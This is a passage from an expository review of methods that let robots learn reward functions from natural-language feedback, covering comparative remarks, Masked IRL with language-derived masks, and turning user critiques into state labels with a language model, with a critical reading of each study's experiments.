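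Hirota and colleagues also found that, with pairwise preferences, the robot got better at predicting which of two trajectories a user would prefer but worse at choosing the single best trajectory. A robot usually needs to perform only one trajectory, so choosing the best one matters more in practice.

These simulations favour language in two ways. The simulated users take their sentences from the collection that Yang and colleagues built to train and test the encoders, so they never raise an unfamiliar topic. They also choose a remark by comparing the robot's motion with the best possible one, whereas the simulated users who give pairwise preferences compare only the two motions they are shown.

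### Ten people and a spoon

In their main user study, Yang and colleagues asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. The features in the training data were speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Each person gave 20 remarks in one session and 20 pairwise preferences in another. Half started with remarks and half with preferences. After every five answers, participants rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

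| Number of users satisfied with the method's | Remarks | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 | 1 |
| Adaptability | 8 | 3 |
| Convenience | 6 | 8 |

Survey scores averaged 23.9 per cent higher for remarks. Ratings of the chosen trajectory were also significantly higher over the whole session (p < 0.05), although they dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks. These results are encouraging but not firm, because only ten people took part. The participants rated their own experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average, so they may have been unusually good at guessing what a robot could understand.

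Giving a comparative remark, including typing it, took users 11.3 per cent less time than giving a pairwise preference. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes the method as almost twice as fast. At the measured time per answer, this would be true only if users also needed about 44 per cent fewer answers to reach the same result. That is possible, but the timing data don't establish it.

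Hirota and colleagues tested active choice with another ten people. Survey scores were 8.31 per cent higher than with random choice, but the difference in trajectory ratings was not significant. The robot had only 32 trajectories to choose from and showed 20 per session, so the two methods must often have shown the same ones. A larger set would allow a fairer test.

### Saying which features mattered

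A user can also explain a pairwise preference by saying which features decided it. Peng and colleagues combine the two kinds of answer in a joint loss:

L = (1 − β) · L_options + β · L_features

L_options is the usual loss for a preference between two options. L_features applies the same formula to one feature at a time, for example when a user prefers the colour of one mushroom and the size of the other. In the experiments, β = 0.5 worked best. The robot can learn from L_features which colour or size is better, but it needs L_options to learn whether colour matters more than size.

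The joint loss learns about features the user leaves out from the swapped comparisons in the earlier flight example, where a customer prefers flight A to flight B and mentions only the price. Let a be A's advantage in reward from its price and b its advantage from its number of stops. The original comparison teaches that a + b is positive, and the one with the numbers of stops swapped teaches that a − b is positive. The loss for the pair is

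−log σ(a + b) − log σ(a − b)

For any a, this is smallest when b = 0. With a = 1, for example, it is 0.63 at b = 0 and 0.82 at b = 1. The extra comparison therefore pulls the weight on stops towards zero, much as the implicit loss does for topics that a robot's user doesn't mention.

In Peng and colleagues' simulations, mushrooms had six features, and the method's advantage was largest when only one of them affected the reward. They then had 36 people answer 30 questions each, using reward functions the researchers supplied, and again the full method learned fastest. Their finding that describing the important features takes no significant extra effort is less certain. People who compared options feature by feature, without describing anything, found the task harder and took longer than people who only compared options. It is odd that adding descriptions made the same work feel easier, and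 with 12 people in each group, this may be due to chance.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use the user's reason as a direction in a shared space, as Yang and colleagues do with a remark. This means they don't need the list of features to swap that Peng and colleagues need. They split each trajectory's embedding into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder. They train the first part to account for the preference, and one version also requires the remainder to give both trajectories the same reward.

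They tested this with simulated preferences for picking up the larger of two cubes. In training for this task, the larger cube was always red, so a reward model could succeed by preferring red. They then swapped the colours. A model trained on preferences alone picked the right trajectory 60 per cent of the time, an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method 62 per cent, and the new method 82 per cent. With reasons for only a quarter of the preferences, the new method reached 78 per cent. The first three models also learned a second task in which the larger cube was blue, but it is less clear whether the last one did. That contrast probably helped the new method connect "larger" to size, but it was not enough for the other two methods.

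### Remarks that do not fit

Yang and colleagues' method has trouble with objects missing from its training data. Their test sentences were new, but they came from the same collection of GPT-3.5 paraphrases about the same few features. The 85 per cent accuracy therefore shows that the encoders can handle new wording, but gives little reason to expect them to handle new topics. The language encoder will produce an embedding for "you're too close to the wine glass", but nothing in training has linked that embedding's direction to wine glasses. Hirota and colleagues add that many ordinary remarks, such as "Be careful around that stove", make no explicit comparison.

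A remark about two features raises a different problem, because the training sentences mostly described one feature each. Suppose "farther from the stove, and faster" maps to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two directions. With a linear reward, the explicit loss then only favors weights whose sum is positive, which would also be true of a user who dislikes speed but likes distance even more. The implicit loss can help if "farther" and "faster" are among the sampled alternatives, since the combined remark scores higher than both only if each weight is at least 0.41 times the other. But the sentence may not land halfway. Hirota and colleagues suggest having a language model split such remarks into single-feature ones. That would work here, but not for "faster, unless it means going near the stove", where one half is a condition on the other.

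*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) handles vague remarks by combining them with physical corrections. A person steers a simulated car away from a hazard while saying something like "Stay away!" One language model marks the features the remark may refer to, and another proposes a change to each feature's weight and a confidence in that change. If the car is near both a cone and a puddle, the confidence is low, so the steering counts for more.

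In simulation, a version that updated the weights from language alone did nearly as well as the full system. But with 15 non-expert drivers, its error was 0.57, against 0.58 for steering alone and 0.46 for both together. The drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which named no feature in the reward. Simulated remarks may therefore not predict how well Yang and colleagues' method would work with ordinary users.

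Another approach lets remarks change the list of features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding distance from the laptop as a feature, broadening it to all electronics and dropping an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In a simulated navigation task that needed all three kinds of edit, the resulting reward scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features. Twelve people who corrected a simulated robot arm rated the system better at understanding their intent than two simpler systems.

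This system could add a feature for the wine glass, which Yang et al.'s encoders were not trained on. But it uses language only to choose the features and learns their weights from demonstrations. If the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the system does not increase the weight on distance from the laptop, although that is the purpose of the comparative remark.

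## Language combined with demonstrations: Masked IRL (2025)

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, divide the work between language and demonstrations much as the feature-editing system does, but their learner has no named features. It sees only raw numbers, such as the coordinates of a robot's hand and of a laptop. A demonstration shows how to act, and a sentence indicates which numbers matter. (This is a different team from Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who used people's reasons for their preferences.)

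### Rewards for commands

The method builds on a decade of work on commands. Earlier systems had mostly translated a command into a sequence of actions, which may fail if the furniture moves. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) instead translated commands into reward functions, and learned the translation from demonstrations of different commands. Their model worked in new environments and on a second robot with different actions, because the goal of a command stays the same when the actions change. But the researchers had to design the possible reward functions by hand.

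*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-designed rewards with a neural network that takes a command and the agent's view of a simulated house and outputs a reward. For "go to the fruit bowl", a good reward function is little more than a fruit bowl detector, so it works in any house, while a policy would need a different route for each one.

The training uses maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann rule to whole trajectories. At each step, the method works out how an agent would behave under the current reward, compares this with the demonstrations, and changes the network's parameters in proportion to

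Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_model(s, a)) · ∇r(s, a, command)

Here ρ is how often the demonstrator or the model takes action a in state s, and ∇r is the direction to move the parameters to raise the reward there. The update therefore raises the reward where the demonstrator went more often than the model predicts, and lowers it where the demonstrator went less often. Computing ρ_model exactly requires a full map of the house, but only during training.

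Fu and colleagues used 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with ten computer-generated demonstrations for each training task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the best actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward trained on the true values | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

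The learned reward transfers to new houses much better than the policy does, but the reward scores assume a planner that knows the new house perfectly. When an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had to explore by trial and error, it succeeded in only 8.0 per cent of tasks in new houses with the learned reward, and in 9.2 per cent with the reward trained on true values. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the goal. Fu and colleagues then added a shaping term, a hint that has the same form as the Φ terms in the first section and does not change which behaviour is best. Success rose to 57.5 per cent with the reward trained on true values but only to 14.9 per cent with the learned one. They attribute this to small errors in rewards learned from demonstrations, which can mislead an agent that has not yet found the large reward at the goal.

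In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model to judge whether a state fulfils a command, using only examples of finished tasks rather than demonstrations. The positive examples were commands paired with goal states, and the negative examples were states the agent reached while learning. The agent received a reward of 1 when the model gave a probability above 0.5 that the state fulfilled the command, and 0 otherwise.

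This goes wrong once the agent becomes good at the task, because its successes then count as negative examples. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by the reward model's score and used only the lowest-scoring 25 per cent as negative examples. In a grid world with 990 commands about coloured blocks, the agent succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time.

They then made all red squares immovable, and success on commands about red squares fell from 98 to 52 per cent. Training the agent further, with the reward model unchanged, brought it back up to 69.3 per cent. The reward model's learned understanding of a command was still useful after the agent's way of carrying it out had stopped working. The main drawback was that the best results required more than 100,000 examples of goal states.

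Fu's and Bahdanau's teams both generated their commands from a fixed grammar, such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". This kept the meanings clear, which the learner needs because each command must be paired with behaviour that fulfils it, and the researchers need to judge success. Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in one corner of the grid is "above" a block in the opposite corner, and ruled that all such relations required the blocks to be immediately next to each other. The houses Fu and colleagues used could contain two beds, and an agent told to go to the bed could not ask which one was meant.

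Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, moved to a standard set of natural-language navigation instructions and generated extra goals for existing trajectories to help the reward generalize. In all these neural systems, the command is just another input, so the network has to learn from data that the word "laptop" makes a bystander's position irrelevant, and it may fail to do so with few demonstrations.

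### What one demonstration leaves open

In Hwang and colleagues' task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee over a table with a laptop on it and a person standing beside it. Suppose someone guides the arm along a path that bends away from the laptop and towards the person. They may want the mug far from the laptop, close to the person, or both, or they may just like curved paths.

In a simple numerical example, the state consists of two distances in metres, one to the laptop and one to the person, and the reward is linear in them. The demonstrated path is 0.3 metres farther from the laptop and 0.3 metres closer to the person than the shortest path. If these are the only two paths, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives the probability that someone with each set of weights would choose the demonstrated one.

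| Weight on distance from laptop | Weight on distance from person | Probability of the demonstrated path | Masking penalty for "Stay away from the laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 0 | −10 | 95% | 5 |

The demonstration fits all three equally well, just as flight A fitted both Ana and Ben. The last column shows how a sentence can separate the three.

### Two losses

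The real state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the command along with a description of these numbers and returns a mask, m, with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask has 1s for the positions of the hand and the laptop and 0s for the other 13 numbers.

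The first loss is the usual one for maximum-entropy IRL:

L_IRL = −Σ log P(τ | ℓ)

Here τ is a demonstration, ℓ is the command that goes with it, and P is the probability that the Boltzmann rule gives τ among all possible trajectories. There are too many trajectories to sum over, so Masked IRL uses a sample.

The second loss, averaged over the demonstrations, penalizes the reward for depending on anything the mask rules out:

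L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

The sums run over the states s in a demonstration and the 19 components j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The factor 1 − m_j is zero when j is relevant, so the loss only penalizes changes in the reward caused by irrelevant components. Training minimizes L_IRL + λ · L_mask, where λ is 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot.

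The added number averages ½, so it changes a linear reward by half the weight's absolute value on average, which gives the penalties in the table. The masking loss therefore pulls irrelevant weights towards zero without affecting the others. Peng and colleagues' swapped flights have a similar effect on features that a customer doesn't mention. The robot still has to learn from the demonstrations and the words "stay away" whether the laptop is good or bad, because the masking loss doesn't determine this.

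The command also goes into the reward network. T5 turns it into an embedding, and a small network uses the embedding to compute two numbers for each component of the state, one to multiply it by and one to add. Multiplying a component by zero stops it from affecting the reward. Once the network has learned from the training commands which components to ignore, it can do this for a new command without a new mask.

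### Why deletion fails when the mask is wrong

A simpler design sets every irrelevant number to zero before it reaches the network. This also did better than a network without masks when the masks were perfect. With masks from GPT-4o, this design did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the masking loss still helped.

Suppose the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant in one of five demonstrations. Deleting the laptop's position from that demonstration leaves the bend in the path, which the reward model can then attribute only to something else that changed, such as the mug getting closer to the person. It therefore learns a false preference. The masking loss keeps the laptop's position in the input, so the model can still attribute the bend to the laptop, consistent with the other four demonstrations, while incurring a penalty on the fifth.

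The penalty works only if few enough masks are wrong. In the two-distance example, suppose λ is 1 and each demonstration moves the mug 0.3 metres farther from the laptop and changes nothing else. If one mask in five is wrong, the weight on the laptop is about 2.3. If more than three in ten are wrong, the weight stays at zero, and the robot ignores the laptop as it would if the laptop distance had been deleted. A larger λ lowers this limit. The method should therefore cope with a language model that makes occasional mistakes, but not with one that consistently misreads a certain kind of command.

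Deletion also has a disadvantage when the robot is in use, because a network trained on masked inputs needs a mask for every new command. A mistake in the mask removes information that the robot cannot recover any other way.

### Following "Stay away"

People often leave out part of a command. "Stay away" lacks an object, while "Table" names an object without indicating whether the robot should keep near it or far from it. Hwang and colleagues use the demonstration to fill the gap, in these steps:

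1. The person guides the arm around the laptop and says, "Stay away."
2. A program computes the shortest path between the same two points.
3. GPT-5 receives the command, a description of the scene and both paths, each as a table of 19 numbers at 21 moments. It compares how close each path comes to the table, the laptop and the person.
4. The demonstrated path differs mainly in its distance from the laptop, so GPT-5 returns "Stay away from the laptop". If the path also avoids something else, it can return a second command.
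5. GPT-4o turns the clarified command into a mask, and training continues as before.

The comparison with the shortest path resembles a pragmatic listener's reasoning about what else a speaker could have said. Somebody with no preference would presumably have taken the direct route, so the detour needs an explanation. The method can therefore only detect preferences that require a detour. If the laptop is at the far end of the table, the shortest path already avoids it, and the demonstration doesn't help identify what "Stay away" refers to.

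Hwang and colleagues tested this step on six simple preferences, for being close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5's suggestions included the right command 76.4 per cent of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when the relation is missing, so the comparison clearly helps. GPT-5 gave only 1.12 suggestions on average, so counting an answer as right if any suggestion matched probably made little difference. The prompt probably helped more, because it includes advice for this particular scene, such as judging distance from the table by height and distance from the person horizontally. A new kitchen would need new advice, or a model that doesn't depend on it.

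Clearer commands also led to better masks. In the table, precision is the share of components marked relevant that were actually relevant, recall is the share of relevant components that the mask marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

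Given only "Stay away", GPT-4o marks too many components as relevant, which is reasonable when the object isn't named. Clarification removes many of the extra components, but recall falls slightly, probably because a wrong clarification leaves out the object the person meant. Omitting a relevant component is more harmful than including an extra one, because it pushes the learner away from the right answer instead of leaving it about where it would be without a mask.

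The perfect recall for clear commands was measured on commands about a single object. In the main experiment, a command could cover up to five features, and the masks were presumably worse, since deletion would otherwise have performed better there.

### How much the masks help

For the main simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences by five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 preferences excluding the all-zero case. They measured the win rate, or how often the learned reward gives the higher score to the better of two unseen trajectories, for which guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

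The baseline, a version of Fu and colleagues' method, was the same network trained without masks. In the most favourable comparisons, Masked IRL's win rate was 15 per cent higher, and it needed 4.7 times less data to reach the same level. In *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, a shorter version of the work, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu found that the masking loss helped most when one feature mattered and least when all five did. This is to be expected, since a mask is of little use when there is hardly anything to ignore.

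In simulation, Masked IRL trained its networks on 40 preferences, then trained them further on demonstrations of 30 new ones before testing them on those 30. The results therefore show that the robot learns a new preference quickly, but not that it can act on a new command without further training.

With ambiguous commands, Masked IRL's win rate on new preferences was 21.4 per cent higher than the baseline's, but Masked IRL received clarified commands while the baseline received the original ones. The difference therefore reflects both the masking loss and the clarification. A network given only "Stay away" must produce the same reward whether the user means the table, the laptop or the person, so it will be wrong for some users, with or without a masking loss. Clarified commands improved the baseline too.

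The researchers also ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate round. They identified that round using the correct answers, which a robot in somebody's home would not have. The 76.4 per cent is an average over all five rounds, so it is a fair estimate of how well clarification works, but the win rates that depend on clarification are probably too high. In the shorter version of the work, a robot that had to clarify each ambiguous command from one demonstration had a win rate of only 63.1 per cent. That version used GPT-4o to clarify commands and a state of nine numbers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

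### On a real arm

For the real-robot data, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports 50 demonstrations, but 50 is the number of preferences.) This time there was no further training on the test preferences, so the robot had to rely on the command.

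Each learned reward picked the best trajectory from a fixed set, and the researchers measured its regret against the truly best one in the set. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8 per cent lower than the baseline's with masks from the language model, and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks. I find this the most convincing result in the paper because it measures the motion the robot would choose and uses human demonstrations. The *Masked IRL* project page gives an example with the command "Stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face." The baseline often failed to do both at once, while Masked IRL did both and kept the cup upright.

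Masked IRL's rewards also changed less than the baseline's when the researchers added noise to irrelevant components, but this result is less informative because the masking loss trains the network to do exactly that.

The experts also followed assigned preferences, and the researchers computed the true reward from a formula, as they did in simulation. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates imperfect human motion, but it does not test whether the method can learn people's own preferences or handle the words they would use to describe them.

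Varied wording could be a separate problem. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 1,024 random trajectories in a small maze with ten possible goals, and varied how many different commands referred to those goals. The agent usually succeeded with fewer than 16 commands, but did much worse as the number rose towards 512, because it had fewer examples of each. Doubling the size of the network did not solve this. However, the commands were arbitrary numbers, so nothing in them indicated which ones meant the same thing. Masked IRL should handle paraphrases more easily, because T5 gives similar sentences similar embeddings.

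### What the speaker leaves out

The masks also assume that people don't care about anything unrelated to their command. If a command is clear, the language model marks everything unrelated to it as irrelevant, and the masking loss trains the reward to ignore it. This assumption held in the simulation because unmentioned features had a weight of zero. But someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" almost certainly also wants the coffee to stay in the mug. A mask that follows the command closely marks the mug's rotation as irrelevant, even if every demonstration keeps the mug upright.

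MIT AeroAstro describes the method as useful where people leave crucial things out of a prompt. That holds for an unfinished command like "Stay away", but not for a finished command that omits a second concern, because the clarification prompt requires GPT-5 to keep the original wording and only fill in the gap. A robot told to "stay close to the table" would therefore learn to disregard the laptop. One remedy might be to give the language model a list of things that nearly everyone wants, such as not spilling coffee, and exempt the related components from masking.

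Demonstrations have a similar gap. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to attend to it. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β in the Boltzmann rule:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

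If βᵢ is zero, the weight wᵢ drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations carry no information about it. The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, names them in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the robot named the neglected feature. They worsened it by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. Most of the benefit of naming the feature came from knowing how to interpret the new demonstrations. The robot could assume that the person was attending to that feature and give it a high β. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer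 significant.

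## Critiques turned into labels: Martín-Urcelay et al. (2026)

Masked IRL needs demonstrations, but people often find it easier to say what is wrong with an attempt than to do the task themselves. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues have a person watch the agent and write a critique. A large language model turns the critique into a list of states labelled good or bad, and the researchers train a reward model on these labels. The language model only supplies training examples, whereas in some other systems it writes the reward function as code.

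### From a critique to labels

The main experiment takes place on a grid of 5 by 10 squares, which stands for a house with a few landmarks in it, such as a sofa and a clock. The agent makes ten moves, each either right or up. It should follow a target path, which the person can see marked in grey but the agent cannot. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent follows the path that scores best under its current reward model.
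2. The person looks at this path and writes a critique.
3. A program combines the critique with a list of the squares the agent visited and the names and positions of the landmarks.
4. GPT-4o reads all this and returns a list of squares, each with a label of 1 (on the target path) or 0 (off it).
5. The labels update the reward model, and the agent works out a new best path.

For the fourth step, GPT-4o follows a system prompt, a standing set of instructions with worked examples. It is instructed to decide first what kind of remark it is reading. For example, "To the left of the lamp is good" may praise what the agent did or suggest what it should do next. Both readings give positive labels, but praise applies to squares the agent visited, while a suggestion may apply to squares it missed. The squares have chess-style names because older models confused columns and rows in coordinates such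 as (2, 3).

One participant began a critique with "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock". For the first sentence, the language model has to look up the squares the agent reached in those steps and label them 1. For the second, it finds the clock in the list of landmarks and gives a 1 to the square above it, b3.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback (RLHTF)*, a poster about the method (Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi), gives an example of negative feedback. "The first move is wrong" puts a negative label on 2a, the first square in the agent's list. The person and the model have to number the steps the same way. If only one of them counts the starting square as step 1, every label based on a step number goes on the wrong square.

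### Updating the belief about one square

For each square, the reward model stores a belief about how likely the square is to be on the target path. The belief is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that work like counts of positive and negative labels. Every square starts at Beta(0.5, 0.5). An earlier version of the work, Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback*, spells out the update, which adds 1 to the matching count for each label. After p positive and n negative labels, the mean of the belief is

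mean = (p + 0.5) / (p + n + 1)

| Labels for b3 | Belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| One positive | Beta(1.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Two positive | Beta(2.5, 0.5) | 0.83 |
| One negative | Beta(0.5, 1.5) | 0.25 |
| One positive, one negative | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 |

The agent adds up the means along each possible path and takes the path with the highest total. "Go above the clock" raises b3 from 0.5 to 0.75, so paths through b3 get higher totals. A square that nobody has mentioned stays at 0.5, above the 0.25 of a square with one bad label. The agent therefore switches from a bad route to an untried one, although the method has no explicit rule for exploring.

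If the language model wrongly labels a square positive, one correct negative label only brings the mean back to 0.5, and the agent may well try the square again. Such slow correction matters when there are only four critiques per room.

The squares also share no features, so what the agent learns applies to only one room. If somebody moved the clock, the agent would still go to b3. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, by contrast, a remark about a laptop becomes a rule about distance that still works when the laptop is moved.

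### Telling people how to phrase feedback

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 people, mostly university students, and paid them $10 each for about half an hour. In each experiment, a participant gave feedback four times on one room. Everyone wrote critiques in one part of the session and, in the other, either chose the better of two paths or gave a path a short rating such as "amazing".

Many critiques contained information GPT-4o could not use. One person told the agent to follow the grey path to the star at its end, but the prompt includes neither the path nor the star. Others compared the latest attempt with an earlier one, which is also missing from the prompt, or described movements ("go up more on the right").

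A randomly chosen part of the group therefore received two paragraphs of advice. The advice was to avoid comparing attempts, mentioning the grey path or its ends, or describing movements. Instead, people were encouraged to refer to a step number or a place near a piece of furniture and say whether that step or place was good or bad.

| Feedback | Experiments | Perfect paths after four rounds (%) |
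|---|---|---|
| Critiques, with advice | 51 | 25.5 |
| Critiques, without advice | 45 | 0 |
| Pairwise preferences | 56 | 0 |
| Sentiment ratings | 41 | 0 |
| True reward for each square visited | 50 (simulated) | 25.0 |
| True total for the whole path | 50 (simulated) | 0 |

The advice changed what people wrote about, but they still averaged about 17 words. It raised the accuracy of the labels by 19.1 per cent, to 70.6 per cent. If the increase is in percentage points, the labels were right 51.5 per cent of the time without advice, little better than chance. If it is relative, they were right about 59 per cent of the time. Labels derived from pairwise preferences were right 63.7 per cent of the time.

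The effect of the advice is the study's firmest result. Participants received advice at random, and the final paths were significantly closer to the target when they did (p = 0.0009). Without advice, critiques did not do significantly better than pairwise preferences (p = 0.55). These tests treat every experiment as independent, but one person could contribute up to eight, so a few people who wrote unusually clear critiques may have had a large influence.

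A more capable language model also helps. The researchers gave the same critiques to six other models, the best of which was Perplexity's sonar-reasoning.

| Model | Perfect paths with advice (%) | Perfect paths without advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 25.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| sonar-reasoning | 31.4 | 4.4 |

GPT-3.5 with advice strayed from the target path on an average of 4.7 of the ten steps, compared with 4.5 for sonar-reasoning without advice. So two paragraphs of advice helped about as much as replacing the weakest model with the strongest. Current models would probably make better use of vague remarks than these older ones, but they still couldn't find a grey path that is missing from the prompt.

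### How a critique can beat the true reward

After a single critique, the agent's error fell by 42 per cent in the group with advice. It fell less when the agent received the true reward for each square, because those rewards only cover squares the agent has visited. If the agent takes a wrong turn, the true rewards show that the new squares are bad, but the agent has to guess which of the others are good unless a person names one.

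An example shows the size of this advantage. Ten moves with two options each give 1,024 possible paths. Suppose the agent starts at a1, so b3 is three moves away. "Steps 1 and 2 are correct" settles the first two moves, and "Go above the clock" settles the third. An ideal learner would have 128 paths left to consider, so the two sentences carry three bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a pairwise preference.

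By the fourth round, the true reward had overtaken the critiques, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Its labels are always right, whereas about three in ten of GPT-4o's were wrong. The nearly equal success rates of 25.5 and 25.0 per cent are weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. With 13 perfect paths in 51 experiments, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 39 per cent. (The other figure cannot be exact if there were 50 simulations, since a quarter of 50 is 12.5.)

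The performance of an agent given the true reward is also not a fixed benchmark. In the 2024 version, an agent with the true reward for each square found the right path after two rounds. That version leaves deliberate exploration to later work, and an agent that chose its paths to learn from them might make better use of the true reward.

The participants also had the advantage of seeing the goal on the screen, and a patient participant could have dictated it square by square. But one of the paper's arguments for critiques is that people find it easier to criticize an outcome than to state a goal precisely. Someone who dislikes the route a robot takes through their kitchen may not have a better one in mind, and their critiques would then be mostly about squares the robot had already visited.

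### Whether the comparisons were fair

Critiques with advice beat sentiment ratings by a wide margin (p < 10⁻¹³). The sentiment baseline is a much simpler version of the method from *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback*, though the paper presents it as that method. It computes one sentiment score and applies it to every square on the agent's path. Sumers and colleagues first identify what each remark is about, and spread only general praise or criticism over the whole path. With a list of landmarks, their method could have assigned "Above the TV is good" to the right square.

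Participants in this group were also asked only to rate the whole path, so they had little reason to name a square. The experiment therefore shows that a critique is more useful than a rating, but not that a language model learns more from a critique than the older method would. A fair test would give both methods the same critiques. I would still expect the language model to do better, because the older method cannot connect "steps 1 and 2" with particular squares, but the margin would probably be smaller.

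The preference baseline is simplified too. It labels every square where the two paths differ, whereas the usual method applies the Boltzmann rule to each path's total reward. A path can be better overall and still contain bad squares, which the baseline would label incorrectly.

Counting perfect paths is also a poor test of preferences, because four choices between two options can lead the agent to at most 16 different paths. If all 1,024 paths were equally likely to be the target, even an ideal preference method would find it at most 1.6 per cent of the time. Average error is a better measure, and critiques with advice still had the lower error (p = 0.0024). However, this comparison is per round, and writing 17 words takes longer than choosing between two pictures.

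### A robot arm and a Rubik's cube

The grid is small enough that the method can store a belief for every square. For larger problems, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues train a neural network on the labels instead. They tried this first on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints whose fingertip should stay close to a red ball. The person watches a video with frame numbers and coloured circles added, and can write remarks such as "The movement from frame 4 to 8 is wrong."

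GPT-4o receives the positions of the circles and the arm's movements but not the position of the ball. On the poster, "Go to the left of the blue point" becomes a good state with a fingertip position and a speed of zero, but no angle for the arm. A program fills in the missing angle with one from a randomly chosen state in the video. The arm may be unable to reach the resulting pose, since the joint angles determine where the fingertip is. But good states with many different angles teach the network that the angle doesn't matter.

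Ten critiques increased the arm's reward by 40 per cent. With ten pairwise preferences, the agent at first kept the arm fully bent, and it needed many more comparisons to approach the ball. The true reward worked better than either kind of feedback. One of the researchers gave all the feedback, for three positions of the ball, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how well it would work for other people.

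GPT-4o could not see the ball, but the reward network's input included the fingertip's distance from it. A few labels may be enough for the network to learn that a short distance is good, which is close to the true reward. The preference method had the same input, so the distance measurement does not explain the difference between the two methods. It does make the task easier than it would be for a robot that cannot measure its distance from the goal.

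In the other experiment, the agent turns the layers of a Rubik's cube to make an orange X on the front face. GPT-4o reads the colours of the nine front squares after each turn and labels whole patterns as good or bad. After ten critiques, again from one of the researchers, the agent produced the X. With ten preferences instead, it showed no meaningful improvement. When trained on the true reward, which gives 2 points for each correct square on the diagonals, the agent got stuck with three of the five squares correct, even after the researchers adjusted the learning rate.

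They attribute this to the evaluator's ability to adapt to the agent's progress, and the critiques in the paper's appendix fit that explanation. Early on, the evaluator calls a face with three of the orange squares good. Once the agent gets that far, the evaluator points out that two squares are still missing. The true reward still gives 6 points for the same face, so an agent that would have to break up the pattern to complete it has a reason to stay where it is.

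But all ten critiques also state the goal, an X made of orange squares, so GPT-4o could label the finished pattern as good after the first critique, even if the agent had never produced it. This makes the experiment more like following a written goal than learning from criticism. People choosing between two videos could not name the goal, and people in the grid experiment had been advised not to mention it.

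The researchers also tried an Italian flag. With five critiques, the agent earned nearly twice as much reward as with five preferences, but it stopped at 6.67 out of a possible 7.88. They suggest that the result already looked good enough to the evaluator, and an agent that learns from critiques has nothing more to learn from once the evaluator stops giving them.

### Who should adapt to whom

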